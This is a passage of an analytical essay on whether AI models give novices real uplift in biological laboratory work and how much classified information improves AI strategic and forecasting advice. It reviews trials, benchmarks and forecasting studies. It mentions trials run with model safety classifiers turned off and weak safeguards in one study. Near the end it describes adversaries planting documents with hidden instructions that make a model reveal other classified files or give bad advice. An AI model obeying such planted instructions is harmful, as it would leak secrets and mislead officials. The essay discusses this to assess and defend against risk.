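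*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of the biosecurity research group SecureBio, instead ranks skills by how long they take to learn. The paper estimates that a beginner can learn to measure liquids and keep samples sterile in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to carry out all the steps of a procedure in order and recognise its common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to different equipment takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that no document covers takes years.

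AI advice could plausibly replace many unwritten tips, but it can't supply manual skill gained through practice or a team that works well together. Much of the dispute is therefore about which of these are needed to make a weapon.

### Stepnogorsk and the case for a high barrier

Ouagrham-Gormley's main example is an anthrax weapon that a Soviet institute in Russia designed and a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had to produce. The plant received samples and extensive written instructions but still needed five years. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until some of the designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, expertise and local conditions took three more years, and the result differed from the original weapon.

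This is good evidence that full documentation isn't enough for a large factory, but weaker evidence about a small group that wants a small quantity. Some of those years also went on experiments that any new plant would have needed. The plant eventually succeeded, so the lack of know-how caused a long delay but did not prevent the weapon, as with the early copies of the atomic bomb.

Her other argument is that a weapon requires many stages of work, each with its own skills, and that most studies of AI look only at the first. In both the American and Soviet programmes, some agents failed at intermediate stages. If, for example, ten stages must all succeed and each has an 80% chance, the whole effort has an 11% chance. An AI system that made one stage certain to succeed would raise this only to 13%, but one that improved every stage to 90% would raise it to 35%. This assumes a single attempt,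 whereas a patient group could repeat failed stages.

Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn from someone who already does it. She cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and its own doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed no one. A reader with laboratory experience replied that Olvera exaggerates how delicate most of the work is, and attributed the cult's failure to "freakish incompetence" that another group might not repeat.

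### The case that the barrier is overstated

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that people can put the necessary steps into words. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also examined past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses, and listed what makes such technical projects succeed. They then asked three AI models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already help a motivated user develop a biological weapon.

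Their evidence suggests that more of the work can be put into words than Ouagrham-Gormley thinks. But explosives, unlike pathogens, don't have to be kept alive, and accurate guidance may still be hard to follow. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that beginners cannot tell good advice from bad, and that even perfect instructions don't give them the skill to adjust a procedure to their own laboratory.

Jia and colleagues think the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. Ordinary people can therefore learn laboratory work, although most of these students had teachers. Researchers needed a trial to find out how far someone could get with AI and no teacher.

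### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit that tests what AI can do in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

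Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI and then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had safety training but no lessons in laboratory skills. The tasks were safe stand-ins for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

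Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier.

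After seeing these results, the team pooled all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced success, though they put the chance of some benefit at about 85%. The team also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on every step except the last one in assembling DNA.

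The trial had little statistical power, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. The result is therefore good evidence that AI did not help as much as the team had expected, but poor evidence that it did not help at all. Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives much the same interpretation.

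Other features of the trial could bias its results in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to set up, and they never had to join the steps into one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks, and many used the AI poorly. For instance, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

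Growing cells was also much easier for beginners than the team had expected, given that people usually learn it from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it. This supports Jia's view of basic skills, while the low completion rate for the whole sequence supports the sceptics of AI uplift.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

When AI doesn't help beginners, they may lack manual skill or the AI may have given them bad advice. Better models could fix the advice even if beginners' manual skill stayed the same. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined participants' conversations and notebooks to distinguish between these causes in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

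The DNA assembly task begins with choices that people can make on a computer, such as which materials to request. A reanalysis found that only 29 people in the AI group made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate among those with a workable plan was up to 41% (12 of 29). The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which would give a rate of only 21% (12 of 56) and made manual skill appear to be the main problem. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those.

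If better advice had given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested any materials, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have had more manual skill. In the terms used earlier, advice and manual skill are complements here. Better advice might have doubled the success rate for this task, but it could not have prevented the remaining failures, since 17 of the 29 people who did have a workable plan still failed.

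Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes the team found, and handle badly written questions much better. The team expects to see more uplift in future trials.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial at Los Alamos, in which researchers asked ten laboratory employees with no bench experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Early volunteers also got bad advice from a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, which often told them to press a red button on machines that had none. The researchers switched to o1, a text-based model, for the trial itself.

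Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. The paper reports totals of four and three after two attempts, but its description of the second attempts implies only two successes in the internet group. Because each group had five people and experts helped anyone who got stuck, the pilot is mainly useful for showing how to run such a trial.

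### What forecasters expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Active Site results before they came out: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecast of how many participants would complete all three core tasks.

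| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, as one would expect if much of their skill is tacit. But there were only 17 virologists, so the gap between the groups may be partly due to chance.

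After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak caused by people, including by accident, in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts look low given the later finding that bad advice had spoiled so many attempts. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7% if a repeat found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it.

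### Why tests on a computer give larger effects

AI helps much more when beginners only have to answer questions. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories, some of which require looking at an image. To score a point, a person or model must pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Chan and colleagues report that the best model in the original study scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialities. That model, OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94% of the virologists, according to METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

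*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 beginners on eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran the study with SecureBio. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for beginners with AI as for those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was just over 17% with AI and about 5% without it.

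On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. Models working alone usually scored even higher, so beginners got only part of the help available to them, as they probably did at Active Site.

The exception was a long virology exercise in which the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. The internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, but the difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI helped less once people no longer had to find the right source. The result is less reliable because of an error in the instructions, but it would fit the idea that access to information and AI assistance substitute for each other in tasks like this.

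This study and the Active Site trial used models of about the same generation, so the difference in their results can't be due to newer models. The most likely reason is that laboratory work requires someone to carry out the correct answer, not just give it. The computer study also had weaknesses, since ten people did most of the written tasks and everyone knew whether they had AI.

Such tests are also becoming less useful for measuring progress. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains are concentrated in the hard tasks, which in theory matter more for real-world risk.

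### Trials with 2026 models

No team appears to have published a large laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models, partly because of timing. METR notes that four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. It proposes a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so finding people who can run a trial is a bigger obstacle than money.

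AI companies have meanwhile tested whether their models improve experts' plans. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's abilities and risks. *Section 2* describes a trial in which participants used AI to write a virology protocol. Those using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for the older Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5, which is older still. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a second trial, on planning a biological catastrophe, the assessors found no plan that was both much improved by AI and likely to succeed.

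According to a summary of the *Claude Mythos Preview* card, experts who tested the model themselves rated its help a median of 2 out of 4, and none gave it the top score. The number of errors is falling, though unevenly, and a plan with four critical errors would still fail.

Five months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The company did not think the model could replace rare experts, whom it called the limiting factor for novel weapons. This is an overall judgement of risk rather than the result of a laboratory trial, and Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain. Still, it suggests that the need for know-how may now be a stronger barrier to novel weapons than to known ones.

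Reflection, the developer of Beam, reached a more reassuring conclusion about beginners. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial in which beginners had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a virus, using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Assessors looked for 14 features that a successful plan should have. Reflection concluded that neither model gave beginners material help, but that conclusion is too strong for a small sample with one extreme result. The trial was also designed to compare the two models with each other, not with the internet alone. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

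Harmless tests show where the newest models still fall short of experts. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed only 27% of tasks that required a complete plan for routine DNA work. Given ten attempts at each task, it still failed to solve 14 of the 50. The model skipped checks that an experienced biologist makes automatically more often than it lacked basic knowledge, which was rare.

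*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real experiments up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory decided. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next experiment, though they often showed that they had the relevant knowledge when given a one-sentence hint. An expert could supply such a hint, but a beginner probably couldn't. With enough laboratory records, developers might also be able to train this judgement into models, which would make this part of tacit knowledge an ordinary data bottleneck.

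### Cameras, robots and contract laboratories

Both groups at Active Site rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some laboratory skills better from a demonstration than from text. An AI system that watches the user's hands might therefore help more than a chatbot.

A team from Stanford and Princeton built such a system, LabOS, which uses camera glasses to follow an experiment and warn the wearer of mistakes. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* reports that junior scientists who trained with it for a week got results in one procedure that were virtually indistinguishable from those of experts. The result is striking, but it comes from the developers, and junior scientists already have laboratory experience. An outside researcher told the magazine that the field needs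 common standards for testing such systems.

Robots can remove the need for manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote the instructions for a robot that moves liquids, while a human assistant sent the model photographs and told it where the materials were. According to Chan and colleagues, the robot assembled DNA correctly in three experiments. They also describe BioMARS, a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people do. Assembling DNA and growing cells were two of the three core tasks at Active Site, so machines can already do part of what its beginners found difficult.

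These machines need a well-equipped laboratory and someone to set them up. Olvera points out that most automated laboratories serve one purpose, and that experts have to recalibrate them for each new procedure. Even the sceptical biosecurity specialists she interviewed expected that general-purpose robots would eventually make expertise easier to transfer. AI could speed this up by setting up the machines itself. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a new test, run only in simulation, of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 can carry out alone.

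A group without the skill can also pay a company to do the work. Many firms already make DNA to order for research. Olvera expects that no legitimate laboratory would turn that DNA into a dangerous pathogen, so an attacker would still have to do the most incriminating steps. Hiring companies therefore reduces the number of skills a group needs, but the group probably still needs some of the hardest ones.

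### Whether anyone can use know-how as a lever

Nobody can control access to tacit knowledge the way an archive controls access to its documents. Universities teach basic laboratory skills to huge numbers of people, and a government could not restrict that teaching without doing great harm to medicine. The need for know-how is therefore mostly a barrier that nobody chose or can adjust. It may still favour legitimate work, since a vaccine laboratory can hire experienced staff and discuss its failures openly, whereas secrecy makes it harder for a covert programme to learn.

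But governments can make know-how harder to acquire or use. Ouagrham-Gormley favours export controls because they force a covert programme to buy equipment from whoever will sell it. The parts may not work well together, so the programme has to do more experiments and runs into more gaps in its knowledge. Stepnogorsk needed three years to adapt a process to one new site, which suggests such disruption could cause long delays.

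She also wants the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, to include on-site inspections. Inspections can help even if they catch nobody, because the threat of one may lead a programme to stop work, move its equipment or destroy documents and samples. She cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo as examples. She is much less keen on regulating AI as a first response and would rather researchers studied what scientists can actually do with it.

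These measures work best against programmes that need special equipment and many people. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that biological threats, unlike nuclear ones, can come from common equipment and naturally abundant materials. Export controls would do little to stop someone who already works in a well-equipped laboratory. Chan and colleagues treat such insiders as a separate risk because they can bypass checks that would stop others. Controls on DNA orders and on the help that AI models give may work better against lone outsiders, who mainly lack skill. The models' safeguards were weak in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, where about 90% of the people with AI gave no sign that the safeguards had hindered them.

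Automation could let people control some of this know-how. When a robot or a contract laboratory does the skilled work, its operator can check who the customer is and what they want to make. When camera glasses record an expert's technique, whoever owns the recordings can decide which models train on them. But the same changes would weaken the barrier to weapons work if operators did not check or the recordings leaked. Olvera thinks proper regulation of automated laboratories is likely, but the rules are not yet in place.

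## How much classified information adds to strategic advice

Too many people have laboratory know-how for anyone to control it, but governments control intelligence reports and diplomatic cables. They decide who may read each one, so they can decide which AI systems may use it. *Classified context* means secret government information supplied to an AI system or its user. If advice on war and diplomacy is much worse without it, governments can influence when AI becomes good at that work, and for whom. If public information is nearly as useful, a commercial model could advise anybody about as well as a model on a secret network.

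### What a commercial model lacks in a crisis

Suppose a foreign minister asks a commercial model how to respond to a neighbour that is massing troops on the border. The model can draw on military history, the day's news and published analysis of satellite images. It has no access to current intelligence, such as an intercepted order to move blood supplies to the front, or to other governments' private positions, such as an ally's promise to close its airspace. The minister would also have to tell it her own side's plans and limits, such as how long the ammunition would last or what she would concede to avoid a war.

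Most of these are facts about the world. Somebody can collect them, and events may later show whether a forecast based on them was right. The minister's aims are a different kind of information. Two ministers could see the same intelligence and agree that an attack is 70% likely, but one would give up a disputed port to prevent it and the other would rather fight. They need opposite advice, and even a more capable model can't tell from facts about the neighbour which minister it is advising.

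Finding a missing fact may require a spy or a satellite, but the minister can type in her own aims if she trusts the system with them. She may be reluctant to, because a neighbour who learned that she would give up the port would demand it. She may also not have decided what she wants, in which case the model's most useful output might be the right questions for her to consider.

Researchers have used forecast scores as a rough test of the value of secret facts, but nobody has a comparable score for advice that depends on undisclosed aims.

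### Intelligence analysts against outsiders

From 2010 to 2015 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament for teams of outside researchers. As *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) explains, it asked more than 200 questions that the agencies had chosen, on subjects from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. The organisers used the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

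Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecaster who gives an invasion a 30% chance scores 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It recruited thousands of volunteers and each year named the top 2% "superforecasters". Its members had no special access to classified information.

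Over the same period, the agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network. Participants traded shares that paid out if an event happened, so the price served as a group forecast. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022) that the market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ended in 2020.

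Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament, and his colleagues compared the two groups on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. Lower scores are better, so if the market had averaged 0.20, for example, the best method would have averaged about 0.13. A November 2013 newspaper column had already said that the top forecasters did about 30% better than analysts who could read intercepts. That figure can't have come mainly from these 139 questions, since fewer than a fifth of them had closed by then.

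*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by a research consultancy and its collaborators, shows that the common conclusion that amateurs with internet access out-forecast intelligence analysts with classified information goes too far, because the two groups' forecasts were combined in different ways. The project's best method took recent forecasts from people who stated probabilities directly, gave more weight to those with good records, and then pushed the combined figure towards 0 or 1. The analysts' forecasts were combined only through a prediction market, and markets with few active traders tend to do worse than well-combined polls. When the project ran its own market, it scored about the same as the analysts' market. The plain average of the project's forecasters was notably worse than the analysts' market.

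The comparison also had no superforecasters-only pool. The winning method used a few dozen superforecasters alongside thousands of ordinary volunteers. Goldstein's team picked it from about 20 methods after the results were in, although several others came within 2% of it. A year later, in the closest anyone has come to a direct comparison, Good Judgment found no significant difference between a superforecasters-only market and the same polling method.

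The tie between the two markets is better evidence of what classified information adds than the 34.7% is, because both sides used roughly the same tool and only one had classified information. On a typical question, that information either added little or made up for something the volunteers did better, and it is hard to say which. The volunteers had joined a contest because they liked forecasting, while some analysts may have treated the market as a break from their real work and bet on countries they didn't cover.

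Classified reports don't do much better. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 reports by leading US analysts and put the same questions to the classified market. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to what happened than those estimates. The five analysts also gave their own forecasts before and after reading the reports, and these did not become more accurate on average.

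Both sides of that comparison had access to secrets, so it mostly tests how agencies combine what they know. The result also depended heavily on the five readers. technicalities and colleagues note that the readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145, which is good, to 0.362, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Still, if secrets made a large difference to most forecasts, reading a well-sourced classified report would probably have helped more than it did.

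### Why secret information looks better than it is

Officials may not notice when secrets add little. *The Secrecy Heuristic* describes three experiments on how people judge foreign policy information. In one, people gave secret information more weight than public information when they made recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, they rated documents attributed to the State Department and the National Security Council as better when they were secret. The researchers argued in The New York Times that people overvalue information simply because it is secret.

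*Reexamining the Distinction Between Open Information and Secrets* (Mercado, 2005), written by an intelligence officer and published in a CIA journal, argues that too many officials assume covert information is superior. It says open sources often equal or surpass covert ones, even on terrorism and weapons proliferation.

An AI adviser with classified context could be more persuasive than it deserves to be, because an official might accept a mediocre answer from a system that had read secret files. The model might also give secret information too much weight, having learned from text by people who do. A developer could test the model for this bias fairly easily by giving it the same invented report twice, marked "secret" once and "public" once, and comparing its forecasts.

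### AI forecasters with public information

At the time of the tournament, getting the most out of public information meant recruiting thousands of people and tuning an algorithm. AI systems can now do much of this work. *AIA Forecaster* (Stadie, Kang and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that searches the news, reconciles several forecasts of the same event and corrects for the model's known biases. The paper reports that the system equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasts.

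A tie took longer to appear on the ForecastBench leaderboard. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, began reporting scores on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. At that point superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on prediction-market questions, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted.

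By July, superforecasters no longer had a clear lead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from them. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would turn up 41% of the time. The figure for Google DeepMind's system was 14%. That isn't enough to show a difference in accuracy, but it isn't strong evidence of equality either.

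Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The institute has to extrapolate from that round to newer questions, and it agrees that the extrapolation gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment also thinks many of the questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, look nothing like the problems decision-makers bring to it. These are fair points, though Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells human forecasts.

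The complaint that AI forecasters copy market prices matters most in a crisis, because a minister who asks about a secret ultimatum has no market price to start from. ForecastBench shows AI systems the market price for some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters as of August 2026 and found none that clearly beat the price it was given, after allowing for the number of tests. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median, so the result applies to humans as well as AI.

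Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest that avoids one of these problems, because it hides the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems and collects new ones each season. The latest result, which Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, put a team of ten professionals ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant. For a yes-or-no event that happens, the score is

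points = 100 × ln(professionals' probability ÷ bots' probability)

The professionals led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, which means they typically gave 22% more probability to what happened. A lead of 0.26 points means 0.3% more. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Some sceptics have changed their minds. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the public results support him. On questions that public information can answer, a commercial AI system can now forecast about as well as the best people. Any large advantage for a government adviser must therefore come from something other than forecasting such questions.

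Part of the difficulty of strategic advice may come from conditional questions. A minister usually wants to know whether a neighbour will attack if she sends reinforcements, not just whether it will attack. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he interviewed thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters.

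Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead the minister. Governments tend to send reinforcements when an attack already looks likely, so attacks may often follow reinforcements even when the reinforcements made them less likely. Alexander describes a partial solution, in which an AI system makes a forecast for every combination of the factors that might affect both the decision to reinforce and the chance of an attack. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but not for a model. In a crisis, however, some of the most important factors are the minister's own plans and what her allies have promised, so the forecast would still need classified context.

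### What an average can hide

An average can be nearly blind to secrets that matter enormously on a few questions. Suppose analysts use public information to put the chance of an invasion at 30%. Suppose also that a secret source would pick up an order to attack in 60% of cases where the neighbour is going to invade, and would pick up something that looks like one in 10% of cases where it isn't. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the signal favours an invasion, is 60 ÷ 10 = 6. By Bayes' rule,

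new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (0.30 ÷ 0.70) × 6 = 2.57

and odds of 2.57 to 1 are a probability of 2.57 ÷ 3.57, or 72%. If the minister would evacuate her embassy at anything above 50%, the signal changes her decision. Silence from the source is useful too. Its ratio is 40 ÷ 90, which lowers the chance of an invasion to 16%.

By the same arithmetic, overrating secret information can lead to the wrong decision. If the source were less reliable than she thought and the true ratio were 2, the correct probability would be 46%, and she would evacuate when she should have waited.

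A study like Goldstein's could understate how much this source helps. A forecaster who says 30% on events that happen 30% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.21. With the source, the forecaster would say 72% in the quarter of cases where the signal arrives and 16% in the rest, and the expected score would be 0.151, which is 28% better. But if the study had 139 questions of equal difficulty and the source was relevant to only three of them, the average would improve from 0.210 to 0.209, or by about 0.6%. A better way of combining forecasts, which helps a little on every question, would improve the average by much more.

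The Brier score also counts a question about oil prices as heavily as one about a war. The questions in such a study need outcomes that somebody can verify, usually from news reports, so they may favour subjects on which public information is already good.

The tie between the two markets is consistent with secrets being almost worthless, but also with their being decisive a few times a year. To find out which, an agency could sort questions beforehand by whether a secret source bears on them. It could then ask the same AI model for forecasts with and without the classified files, and score each group of questions separately. It should also record how often the files would have changed a decision. Agencies have the files and the models, but they have sometimes been reluctant to score their forecasts. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser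 criticized the US intelligence community for not systematically assessing the accuracy of its estimates, and argued that it could.

### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

Secret intelligence clearly mattered in the warning before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *Intelligence and War* (Rovner, 2022) describes how American and British agencies issued blunt assessments of Russia's intentions. They also released details of suspected Russian plans to fabricate a pretext for war, so that the pretext would fail.

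Anyone could see the troops by then, because commercial satellites had photographed them for months. But the photographs couldn't show whether President Putin meant to attack. A government may send troops to the border whether it is bluffing or about to attack, so the pictures were only weak evidence of an invasion, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Many outside observers wrongly thought Russia was bluffing to win concessions, though that was a reasonable guess from public evidence.

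The warnings are hard to compare fairly with public forecasts because Washington began releasing its intelligence in late 2021. Someone who predicted an invasion in February 2022 may have relied on American intelligence reported in the news. A fair comparison would need forecasts from before the first disclosures. After them, even an AI system that could only search the news would have had some of the classified context. Such disclosures may become more common. NATO StratCom COE's *Intelligence and Strategic Communication* (2025) discusses those about Ukraine alongside a wider trend towards openness.

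People also draw different conclusions from the same secret. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, told Le Monde shortly after the invasion that the Americans had been right, whereas French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much harm. Someone who starts at 5% rather than 30% and receives the signal in the example above ends up at only 24%. The prior comes from general judgement about what governments do, and that is the part of strategic advice that a better model could improve without any secrets.

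American officials had good intelligence about Russia's intentions in Ukraine, but many still expected Kyiv to fall within days. In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, partly on the word of a secret source who had invented his story. Secret information can be decisive, as it was in Ukraine, but one success chosen with hindsight isn't evidence of how often that happens.

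### Commercial models on classified networks

US military staff can now put questions about secret material to capable commercial AI models without taking it off a secure network. The Pentagon runs these models inside classified systems as well as on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In May 2026 the department reached agreements with several AI companies to expand their use on classified systems. The Intercept sued to obtain records of the military's close relationship with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

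The Pentagon is now moving its classified work off Anthropic's models. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict uses associated with mass surveillance of US citizens and with fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on access for "all lawful purposes". When negotiations broke down, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and a federal appeals court in Washington had not yet ruled in September. By then about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering.

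The dispute shows that access depends on both the government, which can keep its secrets from a model, and the company, which can refuse to let its model do certain things with them. Michael said that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. With several suppliers, the Pentagon depends less on any one company's terms, and each company has less power to set limits.

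A model on the network may also lack the information it needs. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much as four hours on government systems. The official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. GenAI.mil is unclassified, and *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to it only after months of security testing. Classified networks could easily be more restrictive. If officers have to find each document and paste it in, the model's advice depends on what they think to include.

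Agencies may also ignore good advice. By one estimate, analysts cited the classified prediction market in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime, although it tended to beat traditional analysis. Samotin and her co-authors interviewed 25 national security professionals about why. Sixty per cent pointed to bureaucratic politics and 56% to a lack of interest in numerical probabilities, while only 8% thought the tools were too hard to use. Agencies may be more receptive to AI. Another official told Vincent that staff must run work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

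In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot that will use AI to manage classification. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, quotes a memo that blames outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction". If the pilot speeds up declassification, it could make old files public, and any developer could then train on them. But the system would have to read a large number of secret files, so it would also be an attractive target.

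### Reading secrets and training on them

So far, the main way to give a model classified information is to let it read the information during use, which leaves its weights unchanged. The Pentagon reportedly also plans to let companies train models on classified data, which would change the weights. The two methods solve different problems and can leak information in different ways.

Letting a model read classified documents when it answers a question suits facts that change. A model trained last month can still use a cable that arrived this morning if it is given the text. Training on classified documents suits skills that depend on many examples, such as recognising the signs of a deception campaign across thousands of old reports. Reading therefore addresses an access bottleneck, while training would address a data bottleneck. An AI crisis adviser probably needs access more often, though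 it may also need to train on diplomatic records.

When a model reads classified documents, software outside the model can check the user's clearance before fetching each one. Conversation logs may still keep copies of the text if no one deletes them. An adversary could also plant a document with hidden instructions that cause the model to reveal other files or give bad advice. And an answer can combine several documents into a conclusion more sensitive than any of them. But the damage is limited to what the system fetched, and administrators can quickly withdraw a file.

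Training removes that check. The secrets become part of the weights, mixed with everything else the model has learned, and any user might extract them by accident or on purpose. Nobody can reliably delete one report afterwards. Someone who stole the weights could query the model for as long as they liked. The trained copy would have to stay on classified machines, like a model trained on BDL-4 data.

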